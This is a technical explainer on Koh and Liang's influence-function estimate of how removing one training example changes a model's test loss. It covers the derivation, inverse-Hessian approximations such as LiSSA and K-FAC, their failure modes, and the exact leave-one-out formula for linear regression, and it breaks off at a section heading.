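# Koh and Liang's influence estimate for training examples: derivation, assumptions and failures

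## What question does the influence estimate try to answer?

An influence estimate predicts how much a trained machine-learning model's loss (a score for how wrong its output is) on one test example would change if one example had been missing from its training data. Koh and Liang (2017), two computer scientists at Stanford University, proposed a formula in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* that makes this prediction from the trained model and its data, without training a second model. People want these estimates to trace a model's prediction back to the training examples behind it, find wrong labels and audit datasets. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) adds a newer use, crediting and paying the people who hold rights in the data.

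### Training as a search for the lowest point

A model of this kind is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. The training data are n examples z₁, …, zₙ, each usually an input with the right answer attached, such as an image and its label. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on example z. Training looks for the θ that makes the average training loss

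R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

as small as possible. The minimiser, θ̂, is the value of θ at which R is lowest.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and predicts θ for every example. The training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on a training example z is the squared error, (θ − z)². The average loss is a parabola in θ with its minimum at the mean of the data, so the fitted value is θ̂ = 3.

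The gradient of a loss is the vector of its first derivatives, one for each parameter. With a single parameter, it is the slope of the curve. In the toy case, the slope of R is 2(θ − 3), which is negative to the left of 3, positive to the right, and zero at the minimiser, θ = 3.

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. With one parameter, it is a single number, the rate at which the slope changes, which is 2 everywhere in the toy case. The smaller this number is, the wider and flatter the valley. With p parameters, the Hessian is a p × p matrix. For any direction v, vᵀHv/‖v‖² is how fast the function curves up or down along v, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto. If that number is above zero in every direction, the Hessian is positive definite.

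NYU's *Convex Optimization* (2017) defines a function as convex if its curve never rises above the chord joining any two of its points, and as strictly convex if the curve lies strictly below the chord between those points. A strictly convex function cannot have two lowest points, because the chord joining them would be level and the curve would dip below it. It may have no lowest point, however. For example, e^θ is strictly convex but keeps falling as θ decreases. Strong convexity is a stricter condition, requiring the function to curve upward everywhere by at least some fixed positive amount. The function θ² is strongly convex, but θ⁴ is only strictly convex because its curvature drops to zero at θ = 0.

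The last tool is the first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a curve near some point with its tangent line there. *Single Variable Calculus*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, presents it as a local straight-line model, which the second derivative can extend to a parabola that also captures the bend. The line's accuracy depends on the distance from that point. For a test example with the value 2, the test loss is (θ − 2)², so at θ = 3 the loss is 1 and the slope is 2. At θ = 2.9, the tangent line gives a loss of 0.80, close to the true value of 0.81. At θ = 1.5, it gives −2, which is impossible for a squared loss, while the true value is 0.25.

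### The same training, one example fewer

Koh and Liang start from a counterfactual question: what would the loss on this test example be if that training example had been absent? The direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example z, training again, and comparing. Writing θ̂(−z) for the new minimiser and z′ for the test example, the answer is

L(z′, θ̂(−z)) − L(z′, θ̂).

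A positive number means that removing z raises the test loss, so z was helpful, while a negative number means z was harmful.

In the toy case we can do the retraining by hand. Without the 6, the mean falls from 3 to 1.5 and the loss on the test example falls from 1 to 0.25, a change of −0.75. Without the 2 the change is +1.25, and without the 1 it is +3. The 1 is therefore the most helpful training example, even though the 2 is identical to the test example, because the 1 offsets more of the 6's effect on the mean. Koh and Liang also found that influence differs from similarity in a real model. When they trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, many of the training images with harmful estimated influence on a test image of a 7 were also 7s.

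The toy case also shows why a local approximation might work at all. With only three examples, deleting the 6 moved θ by 1.5, which is where the tangent line broke down. With a hundred copies each of 1, 2 and 6, deleting one 6 moves θ by only about 0.01. The tangent line then predicts that the test loss will fall by 0.0201, and the true fall is 0.0200. One example among many usually moves the minimiser very little. (Here the move in θ was known exactly. Koh and Liang's formula has to approximate that too, using the gradient and the Hessian.)

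Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The dataset had 24 children under ten, of whom 3 had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not, which left 3 returns among 4 children, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. The model's coefficients didn't reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 input features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. The influence estimates did reveal it, because for one misclassified child, they rated each of the four training children 30 to 40 times as influential as the next example. By these estimates, deleting any one of the three who had returned would lower the loss on that child, and deleting the fourth would raise it.

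A formula is useful because leave-one-out retraining, which answers the question directly, takes so much computing. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in their survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, that the method works for any kind of model and that laypeople can understand it. But scoring a whole training set of n examples takes n + 1 trainings. Koh and Liang's experiment on handwritten digits used 55,000 training examples, so at one minute per training the full set of answers would take 38 days of computing. The trainings can run in parallel, and whoever stores the resulting models can reuse them for every later test example, but the method is still impractical for a large language model. Sindlinger and colleagues, who call it infeasible at that scale, scored samples of five million sentences, which would have taken five million pretraining runs by retraining.

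Even exact leave-one-out retraining can miss the combined effect of a group of examples. If a dataset contains two copies of an example, deleting one may change the model very little even though deleting both would change it a great deal. Sindlinger and colleagues list this among the reasons researchers increasingly question leave-one-out retraining as a target.

### When there is no single "model without the example"

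In the toy case, every sensible search for the bottom of the parabola ends at the same point, so "the model without the 6" refers to exactly one model. Strong convexity guarantees this in general, but neural networks don't have that guarantee. Their training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, so two seeds generally give different models from the same data. If we delete an example and retrain with a new seed, some of the change in the test loss will come from the seed.

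Retraining more times can average this noise away. Hammoudeh and Lowd say that estimating one example's effect with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² trainings, or n/σ² for all n examples in the training set, so halving σ takes four times as many. They describe a scheme by Feldman and Zhang that needs less computation. It trains a few thousand models on random subsets of the data and, for each example, compares the average test loss of the models trained with it to that of the models trained without it. Feldman and Zhang used 4,000 models for a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Their scheme estimates the example's average effect on the training procedure, which may differ from its effect on any one model the procedure produces.

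Early stopping causes a separate problem. Engineers often halt training before the loss reaches its minimum, to save computing or to keep the model from fitting its training data too closely, so the parameters they end up with are not θ̂. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that if someone deletes an example and continues training from those parameters, much of the change comes from the extra training rather than the deletion.

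Which example counts as influential can depend on how influence is defined. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, imagine two suspect examples. Deleting the first raises accuracy by 0.1 percent every time. Deleting the second raises it by 1 percent, but only in one training run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. Somebody who will retrain once should delete the first, while somebody who will train many models and keep the best should delete the second. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, and ask how deletion changes that distribution. In their one-dimensional regression, deleting one example shifted the average prediction the most, but deleting a different one changed the distribution the most. The second deletion moved the average only modestly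 but made the predictions far more variable from run to run.

The question has a single answer if it is narrowed to one training run. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, ask how a specific model would have differed without the example, holding its initial parameters and data order fixed. Training is then deterministic and the counterfactual is exact, but it applies to only one seed. Someone who has only downloaded the finished model cannot use this definition. For that case, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, instead measure the model's sensitivity to the example, meaning how differently it develops under further training with and without the example, averaged over the randomness in training.

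Koh and Liang's derivation assumes a strictly convex loss with a single minimiser, and most of these distinctions disappear under that assumption. They matter for neural networks, where Bae and colleagues argue that the formula estimates a different quantity from the one its users have in mind. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) sensibly recommends keeping the target separate from the approximation used to estimate it. If an influence estimate differs from the result of retraining, the approximation may be wrong, or the two numbers may have different targets.

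### Ranking examples and measuring effects

Researchers usually test influence estimates by retraining without some of the examples and correlating the measured changes with the predicted ones. Two coefficients are common, and both run from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation divides the covariance of the two lists by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when the plotted pairs lie on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or intercept. Spearman correlation is the same calculation applied to the ranks of the numbers, so it equals 1 when both lists put the examples in the same order.

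Neither coefficient checks whether the predicted numbers are right. Suppose that retraining shows changes in test loss of 1, 2, 3 and 4 thousandths for four deleted examples, and compare three invented sets of estimates:

| | A | B | C | D | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured by retraining | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | | |
| Estimates ten times too large | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
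| Estimates with every sign wrong | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Estimates with one wild value | 2 | 3 | 4 | 40 | 0.80 | 1 |

All three sets rank the examples correctly, but all twelve estimates are wrong. A user who relied on the set with the wrong signs would think that four helpful examples were harmful.

How much an error in scale matters depends on how the estimates are used. Someone deciding which labels to check first needs only the order of the examples, which stays the same if every estimate is off by the same factor of ten. Claiming that the model would have got a case right without a certain example also requires the size of the effect. Scale errors appear in published comparisons. When Ilyas and Engstrom plotted predicted against true losses, they could use their own method's predictions unchanged, but they rescaled the older methods' predictions to match the spread of the true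 losses.

One large effect can dominate the Pearson correlation. If the measured changes are 1, 2, 3 and 40 and the estimates are 3, 2, 1 and 40, the Pearson correlation is above 0.99, although the estimates reverse the order of the three smaller effects. The Spearman correlation is 0.2.

Variation between random seeds limits how high both coefficients can be. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction into the variance between training runs on the same data, which no method could remove, and a remainder that a better method could. A low correlation with a single round of retraining can therefore come from a poor estimate or from a noisy measurement, and readers can't tell which from the coefficient alone.

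## How is the estimate derived and computed?

Koh and Liang derive their formula by giving one training example z a little extra weight, working out how the minimiser changes in response, and then choosing the weight that cancels z. The formula uses the loss gradients at z and at the test example, which take little compute, and the inverse of the Hessian, which is far too large to compute for most neural networks. Much of the later research on the formula is about how to avoid computing that inverse directly.

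### The derivation

With an extra weight ε on z, training minimises

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Let θ̂(ε) denote the new minimiser. When ε = 0, it is the ordinary minimiser, θ̂. When ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, leaving only the other examples, so the minimiser is θ̂(−z). The derivation in Koh and Liang's appendix relates θ̂ to θ̂(−z).

1. The gradient is zero at the new minimiser: ∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.
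2. Let Δ = θ̂(ε) − θ̂ be the change in the parameters. A first-order Taylor approximation of both gradients around θ̂ gives [∇R(θ̂) + ε∇L(z, θ̂)] + [H + ε∇²L(z, θ̂)]Δ ≈ 0, where ∇²L(z, θ̂) is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on z alone.
3. Since θ̂ minimises R, the term ∇R(θ̂) is zero. Solving for the change gives Δ ≈ −[H + ε∇²L(z, θ̂)]⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂) ε.
4. The ε inside the bracket affects the answer only through terms in ε² and higher powers, which are tiny when ε is small. Dropping them leaves Δ ≈ −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂) ε.
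5. Setting ε = −1/n gives the predicted effect of removal: θ̂(−z) − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

Koh and Liang credit this formula for the parameters to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg. To get from the parameters to the loss on a test example z′, they apply the chain rule, which multiplies the change in the parameters by the gradient of the test loss:

L(z′, θ̂(−z)) − L(z′, θ̂) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

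This is the influence estimate. Published scores often differ from it by a constant factor. Koh and Liang define influence as the derivative with respect to ε, which is −n times the predicted change on removal. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sign of removal but leaves out the 1/n. Koh and Liang's convention reverses the ranking of training examples and the other leaves it unchanged, but anyone who wants the size of an effect has to put the constant back.

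The formula makes two linear approximations, one to the path of the minimiser and one to the test loss. Both introduce errors in the toy case with training data 1, 2 and 6 and a test example of 2. The gradient of the loss on the 6 is −6 at θ̂ = 3, and H is 2, so the predicted change in θ on removing the 6 is (1/3) × (1/2) × (−6) = −1. The true change is −1.5. The estimate is too small because the Hessian in step 4 still includes the curvature contributed by the 6. The slope of the test loss is 2, so the predicted change in test loss is −2, while the true change is −0.75. The two errors partly cancel here, since the linear approximation to the test loss would have given −3 with the exact change in θ.

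With a hundred copies of each number, both errors are tiny, and the estimate for deleting one 6 is within 0.2 percent of the true change.

Koh and Liang say that their derivation rests on asymptotic arguments and is "not fully rigorous". It discards small terms without proving how small they are. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (Fisher, Liu and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula from the implicit function theorem. If the loss is smooth enough and H is invertible, the theorem guarantees that the condition in step 1 defines θ̂(ε) as a differentiable function near ε = 0. Differentiating the condition at ε = 0 gives H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so the derivative is −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). The formula is therefore exact for infinitesimal changes in weight. The error comes from using this derivative to extrapolate to ε = −1/n.

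### What each factor contributes

Koh and Liang explain the factors with logistic regression. Each example has inputs x and a label y, which is either 1 or −1. The model gives the label y the probability σ(yθᵀx), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Writing x′ and y′ for the test example, the predicted change in test loss on removing z becomes

(1/n) · y′y · σ(−y′θᵀx′) · σ(−yθᵀx) · x′ᵀH⁻¹x.

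The factor σ(−yθᵀx) is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label for the training example. It is 0.01 when the model gives the right label a probability of 99 percent, and 0.99 when the model gives the wrong label that probability. Other things being equal, the second example has 99 times the influence of the first. Koh and Liang infer that outliers can dominate a model's parameters. The same factor appears for the test example, so deleting any one training example should have little effect on a prediction that already gives the right label a high probability.

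*Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) expresses influence as the product of the response of the model's outputs to the training targets and the residuals, which are the model's errors on the training examples.

The last factor, x′ᵀH⁻¹x, compares the inputs of the two examples. Without H⁻¹ it would be x′ᵀx, an ordinary measure of similarity. For this model,

H = (1/n) Σ σ(θᵀxᵢ) σ(−θᵀxᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

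which is a covariance matrix of the training inputs (without centring) that gives more weight to examples about which the model is unsure. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of z. Where the inputs vary a lot, moving the parameters would raise the loss on many other examples, so the minimiser hardly moves. Where they vary little, the rest of the data does little to hold the parameters in place.

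This resistance varies with direction. A Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and it multiplies a vector along each one by a number, the eigenvalue, which is the curvature in that direction. H⁻¹ divides by the eigenvalue instead, so a gradient along an eigenvector with curvature 0.01 moves the parameters a hundred times as far as an equal gradient along one with curvature 1.

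H⁻¹ can change the sign of the product between two images. Suppose images have two pixels that usually go bright or dark together, with H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. The ordinary dot product of the images (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) is 0.4, which suggests mild similarity. With H⁻¹ in the middle, the product is −2.8, because the two images break the usual pattern in opposite ways. If both have the same label, the formula predicts that removing one from the training set would lower the loss on the other.

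This also explains the harmful 7s in Koh and Liang's classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, which was a logistic regression. They plotted the full influence on one test image of a 7 against versions with factors missing. When they left out the training-loss factor, many images that should have had almost no influence appeared to have a lot. When they left out H⁻¹, every 7 came out as helpful and every 1 as harmful, since pixel values are never negative and their products can't be either. That is wrong for the harmful 7s. Leaving out both factors reduces the formula to a scaled version of plain input similarity, which tracked the full influence poorly. (The yardstick in this comparison was the full formula. It shows that the factors matter to the answer, and it takes retraining to show that the answer is right.)

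Another of their experiments suggests that H⁻¹ provides useful information beyond the training loss. They flipped a random 10 percent of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails and trained a spam filter on the result. They simulated a person checking the emails in order of each one's influence on its own loss, ∇L(z)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z). This fixed the flipped labels faster than checking the emails with the highest training loss first.

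Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, suggest that the steep directions in a language model correspond to general sentence structure and common vocabulary, and the flat ones to more specific content. They took ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, and measured how similar their gradients were in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, with and without the inverse curvature. Applying the inverse curvature generally made unrelated sentences look less alike, and each sentence was then consistently closer to its own paraphrase than to unrelated sentences. They compare the effect to the way search engines discount words that appear in every document. The reweighting follows from the formula, but twenty sentences are too few to establish what the directions mean.

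### Avoiding the full inverse

Forming the Hessian takes on the order of np² operations for n examples and p parameters, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ more. Koh and Liang's logistic regression for the ten handwritten digits had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian had a manageable 61 million entries. But a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which take up four terabytes at four bytes each, and today's language models have billions of parameters.

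The formula never uses H⁻¹ on its own, though. It uses H⁻¹ multiplied by a gradient, which is a vector with only p entries. Because H is symmetric, we can attach it to the test example and compute

s = H⁻¹∇L(z′, θ̂)

once. The influence estimate for any training example is then (1/n) times the dot product of s with that example's gradient. One inverse-Hessian-vector product per test example replaces one per training example. The straight-line approximation of the test loss makes this shortcut possible. Evaluating the test loss itself at each set of predicted parameters would be more faithful to its curve, but would need a separate product for every deletion.

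Computing s still means solving Hs = v, where H is the Hessian and v is the test gradient. Multiplying a vector by H is much easier than computing H in full. H is the derivative of the gradient, so the product Hu is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along u. Koh and Liang use an algorithm by Pearlmutter that computes this product for one example in about the time it takes to compute an ordinary gradient.

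Hessian-vector products make it possible to find H⁻¹v by minimizing the function ½uᵀHu − vᵀu. Its gradient, Hu − v, is zero exactly when u = H⁻¹v, and if H is positive definite, this point is the only minimum. The conjugate gradient method searches for it along a sequence of directions chosen so that later steps do not undo earlier ones. In exact arithmetic it finishes in at most p steps, and it often gets close in far fewer, but each step goes through all n training examples.

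Koh and Liang's faster alternative adapts a method by Agarwal and colleagues that researchers now call LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-order Algorithm). It starts with the estimate s₀ = v and repeats

new estimate = v + (I − H) · (previous estimate).

If the estimate stops changing, then s = v + s − Hs, which means Hs = v, so s is the correct solution. To save computation, each step replaces H with the Hessian of one randomly drawn training example, which equals H on average. On the ten-digit task, Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps each and got accurate estimates with 50,000 single-example products, fewer than the 55,000 training examples. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential examples.

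For convex models, Fisher and colleagues worked out how many single-example products each method needs. For conjugate gradients, the number grows with n and with the square root of the condition number, roughly the ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest. For random sampling, it doesn't grow with n, but halving the permitted error can double the number of products. They conclude that sampling methods are better overall, because a finite dataset gives only an approximation to the influence in the wider population, and there is little point in solving the equations more precisely than that. This sampling error doesn't arise when the question is about one particular training set, so a more precise solver may still be worth the extra computation.

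### How the recursion can fail

The recursion acts separately along each eigenvector, so a single direction with curvature h and v = 1 shows how it behaves. The estimate s starts at 1, and each step replaces it with 1 + (1 − h)s. The correct value is 1/h.

| Curvature h | Start | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
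| 0.01 | 1 | 10.5 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 100 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 18.5 | about 152,000 | about 3 × 10⁴² | −10 |

The recursion converges almost at once in the steep direction, where the curvature is 0.5, but in the flat direction, where it is 0.01, a hundred steps reach only 64 of the correct value of 100. Stopping early therefore shrinks the result in flat directions, much as damping does (adding a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that it can be inverted). *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that J steps of size α approximate exact inversion with an extra damping of 1/(αJ), which the user may not have chosen or know about. For a hundred steps of size 1, the extra damping is 0.01, which is negligible beside a curvature of 0.5 but doubles a curvature of 0.01.

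In a direction with negative curvature, the estimate has the wrong sign from the start and grows without limit. Strict convexity rules out such directions, but neural networks have them. Conjugate gradients also need a positive definite Hessian. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports trying them on the unmodified Hessian of a model that processes images and text. The solver kept running into negative curvature and stopping early. None of the ten most influential training examples after 10 iterations were in the top ten after 160, so the list depended on the choice of when to stop.

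Too much curvature also breaks the recursion. If h is above 2, then 1 − h is below −1, and the estimate flips sign and grows at each step. Koh and Liang avoid this by scaling the loss down, which amounts to taking smaller steps, and they tune the scale by trial when they have no bound on the curvature. Klochkov and Liu instead estimate the largest eigenvalue and set the step size from it. They use the Gauss-Newton matrix, a substitute for the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues. Its largest eigenvalue was about 270 for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, and about 5,600 for Mistral, a language model with 7 billion. The corresponding step sizes are 0.003 and 0.0002.

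Even with the right step size, sampling too few examples at a time can make the recursion diverge. Suppose one example in a hundred has a curvature of 100 and the others have none, so the average is 1. With steps of size 1, the estimate is correct on average, but each time the example with curvature comes up, it multiplies the previous estimate by −99, so individual runs diverge in both directions. Klochkov and Liu prove that the batch has to be large enough to prevent this. Their recommended minimum is 100 images for ResNet-18 and between 30 and 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the language models they examined, less than one typical training sequence.

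They argue that plain LiSSA is more practical for large models than its reputation suggests, and that 2,000 steps are enough for Mistral with a damping of 5.0. By their rule, the number of steps is inversely proportional to the damping, so a damping of 0.05 would take 200,000. The calculation is feasible because the heavy damping treats all directions with a curvature well below 5 as nearly alike.

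### Cheaper substitutes for the Hessian

Most current work on neural networks replaces the Hessian before inverting it, usually with the Gauss-Newton matrix, G. This matrix includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but omits the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. Suppose a model with one parameter outputs θ², the target is 1, and the loss is ½(θ² − 1)². At θ = 0.5, the second derivative of the loss is −0.5, which is the sum of two terms. The first, (2θ)² = 1, is the Gauss-Newton value. The second, which Gauss-Newton omits, is −1.5, the product of the model's error (−0.75) and the second derivative of its output (2).

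For the usual losses, G has no negative eigenvalues, so a little damping makes it invertible. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes the damped version as standard practice. For logistic regression, the substitution changes nothing, because the outputs are linear in the parameters and the remainder is therefore zero. Hong and colleagues list other cases in which the remainder is small, including networks that fit every training example almost perfectly and very wide networks that stay close to linear during training. In other cases, the substitution discards information about the curvature, some of which may matter for influence.

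G is as large as H, so it needs further simplification. One approach, by Schioppa and colleagues, uses Arnoldi iteration to find the directions with the largest eigenvalues, inverts the curvature along those, and sets the rest to zero. Fisher and colleagues show that, for convex models, this works well if the eigenvalues fall off quickly. However, it discards the directions that an exact inverse would magnify most.

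Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) approximates G by ignoring interactions between layers, which leaves one block for each layer. Within a layer, the gradient for the weight that connects input i to output j is the value of input i times the gradient at output j. Each entry of the block is therefore the average of a product of two inputs and two output gradients. K-FAC replaces this with the average product of the two inputs times the average product of the two output gradients, as if the inputs and output gradients were independent. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the block has a trillion entries, but K-FAC can invert its approximation by inverting two matrices with a million entries each.

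K-FAC's assumption does not hold in general. Hong and colleagues point out that weights that are rarely active may also rarely receive large gradients, which K-FAC cannot represent. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but remeasures the curvature along each one from the data. This corrects the eigenvalues but not any error in the eigenvectors. Wang and colleagues add that there is no simple way to make EK-FAC more accurate with more computation, whereas LiSSA approaches the exact answer if it runs for long enough.

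Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in their review *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, conclude that EK-FAC's error is significantly smaller than LiSSA's for large models. Their error bound doesn't support this, because it assumes that EK-FAC's eigenvectors are exact.

With all of these methods, finding the most influential examples in a dataset still requires taking the dot product of s with the gradient of every training example. According to *LoRIF* (2026), storing or recomputing those gradients remains a bottleneck at scale even when the inverse takes little compute, and researchers often compress them into fewer dimensions.

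### Does more accurate curvature give better attributions?

Two studies from 2025 found that computing the inverse more accurately improves the estimate. The improvement was not guaranteed, because the formula rests on assumptions that neural networks break, and these could make the estimate wrong even with an exact inverse.

Hong and colleagues trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each with only 64 pixels, so they could compute the full Hessian and compare it with each substitute. For every configuration, they retrained about 5,000 times on random halves of the data. They added up the influence estimates for the examples in each half and took the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the results measured after retraining. Researchers call this correlation the linear data-modelling score. It tests only the order of the predictions, and only for large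 groups of examples.

The ranking was consistent. The Hessian did as well as Gauss-Newton or better, followed by Gauss-Newton without interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The gaps narrowed as training approached convergence and widened in deeper networks. The researchers also split the total loss of quality between the Hessian and K-FAC into the contributions of the individual simplifications. These are the results for a network with eight layers, after 10 and after 1,000 passes through the data:

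| Simplification | Share of curvature error, 10 passes | Share of lost score, 10 passes | Share of curvature error, 1,000 passes | Share of lost score, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | under 1% | 5% |
| Ignoring interactions between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| EK-FAC's factored directions | 30% | −2% (slight gain) | 51% | 9% |
| K-FAC's factored eigenvalues | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

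The simplifications that hurt the attributions most are often different from those that distort the matrix most. Early in training, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix barely changed the measured curvature error but accounted for most of the lost score. Choosing an approximation by how closely it reproduces the Hessian could therefore lead someone to simplify the wrong step. The study used no damping and discarded all eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value. It didn't test other cut-offs, so each simplification's exact share of the lost score may depend on that choice.

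Wang and colleagues worked with larger models, including an image classifier and a fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Their method, ASTRA, runs a recursion like LiSSA's but uses EK-FAC to rescale each step, so that steep and flat directions converge at more similar speeds. It usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, while the ordinary recursion can need thousands. ASTRA beat EK-FAC on the same kind of test in almost all settings. The largest gain was for ResNet-9, a convolutional image classifier, for which EK-FAC needs extra assumptions. The correlation there rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA, although averaging the estimates over several trained models also helped raise the ASTRA figure.

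The same researchers tested whether the flat directions matter by restricting the estimates to directions with eigenvalues above a series of thresholds. Keeping only the steep directions lowered the score substantially on two image datasets. The score also kept rising after the solver had converged in the steep directions, because its solution was still improving in the flat ones. These results are evidence against discarding flat directions or stopping the recursion early. They may also help explain why influence estimates computed with LiSSA did worse than a plain dot product of gradients, which uses no curvature, in some published comparisons that Wang and colleagues cite.

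The case for finer approximations is weaker for large language models. Sindlinger and colleagues reported in November 2026 that, in their experience, EK-FAC's correction of the eigenvalues "does not clearly improve attribution", so they used plain K-FAC to save a pass through the training data. In the digit networks, by contrast, the lack of that correction accounted for 39 percent of the lost score after 1,000 passes. The layers of those networks had 16 units each, and Hong and colleagues warn that their ranking of the methods may not hold for larger models.

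## What does Cook's analysis of linear regression show about the estimate?

Even with an exact inverse Hessian, the influence estimate has an error, which we can calculate exactly for linear regression. A formula that statisticians have used since the 1970s gives the true change in the parameters when one example is deleted from a least-squares fit, which is the influence estimate divided by 1 − h. Here h is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on its inputs and measures how strongly the example affects its own fitted value. The estimate therefore always understates the change in the parameters, most of all for the examples with the most leverage.

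### From small changes in weight to deletion

The idea behind the estimate began as a variation on the jackknife, a general method for estimating the variance or bias of a statistic. The jackknife recomputes the statistic with each observation left out in turn, then combines the results. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, pointed out that leaving out an observation is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Jaeckel proposed giving it only slightly less weight than the others and taking the limit as the difference goes to zero. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, treat the infinitesimal jackknife and influence functions as two names for one method.

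Two years later the statistician Frank Hampel used the same kind of derivative to study robustness, in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974). The influence curve describes how a statistic responds to a tiny amount of extra data at a given value. As that value moves away from the rest of the data, the response of the mean keeps growing while that of the median levels off, so one extreme observation can greatly distort a mean but hardly affects a median.

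Jaeckel and Hampel both used the derivative itself, whereas Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, started from deletion. Analysts at the time looked for problem observations mainly by examining the residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted values. Hammoudeh and Lowd recount that several early methods treated the example with the largest residual as the most likely outlier. Others had argued that the variances of the residuals contain extra information, but this left analysts with two numbers for every observation and no rule for combining them. To resolve this, Cook measured how far the fitted parameters move when an observation is removed. Calculating this for all n observations takes one regression rather than n + 1, using algebra for which Cook refers to a 1974 paper by Beckman and Trussell.

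Koh and Liang cite a 1980 article by Cook and Sanford Weisberg for the general technique and the pair's book *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982) for the formula. The estimate therefore came to machine learning from statistics, which already had an exact formula for the effect of removing an example in linear regression, its main model.

### The exact formula and the missing factor

A linear regression predicts θᵀx for an example with inputs x and target y, and the loss is ½(y − θᵀx)². Let X be the matrix with one row of inputs for each training example. Two numbers describe the example we want to delete:

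- its residual, e = y − θ̂ᵀx
- its leverage, h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

If an example's target went up by 1 and nothing else in the data changed, its fitted value would go up by its leverage, h. Leverage depends only on the inputs and is high for an example whose inputs are unlike the others'.

Let Δ be the change in the parameters when we delete the example and refit. The loss is quadratic, so its gradient is a linear function of the parameters, and setting the gradient of the remaining loss to zero gives an exact equation:

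(XᵀX − xxᵀ)Δ = −xe.

Moving the term with xxᵀ to the right-hand side gives

XᵀXΔ = −x(e − xᵀΔ).

The bracket is the residual of the deleted example under the new fit. Call it r. Multiplying both sides by xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹ turns the equation into e − r = −hr, so r = e/(1 − h). Putting this back gives the exact deletion formula:

θ̂(−z) − θ̂ = −(XᵀX)⁻¹xe / (1 − h).

For the influence estimate, the gradient of the loss on the example is −xe and the Hessian is XᵀX/n. The predicted change, (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂), is therefore

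−(XᵀX)⁻¹xe.

This is the same expression without the factor 1/(1 − h), so the estimate has the right direction and exactly 1 − h times the true size. It is 1 percent too small when the leverage h is 0.01 and 90 percent too small when h is 0.9.

The missing factor corrects for the example's effect on its own residual. The estimate uses the residual e from a fit that includes the example, and the example pulls that fit towards itself. This makes e smaller than r, the error that a model fitted without the example would make on it. Replacing e with r would make the influence estimate exact.

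In their derivation, Koh and Liang lose the factor when they replace the Hessian of the remaining examples with the full Hessian. In the toy case with the numbers 1, 2 and 6, each number has a leverage of 1/3, so the predicted change in θ was only two-thirds of the true change.

### Four points and a line

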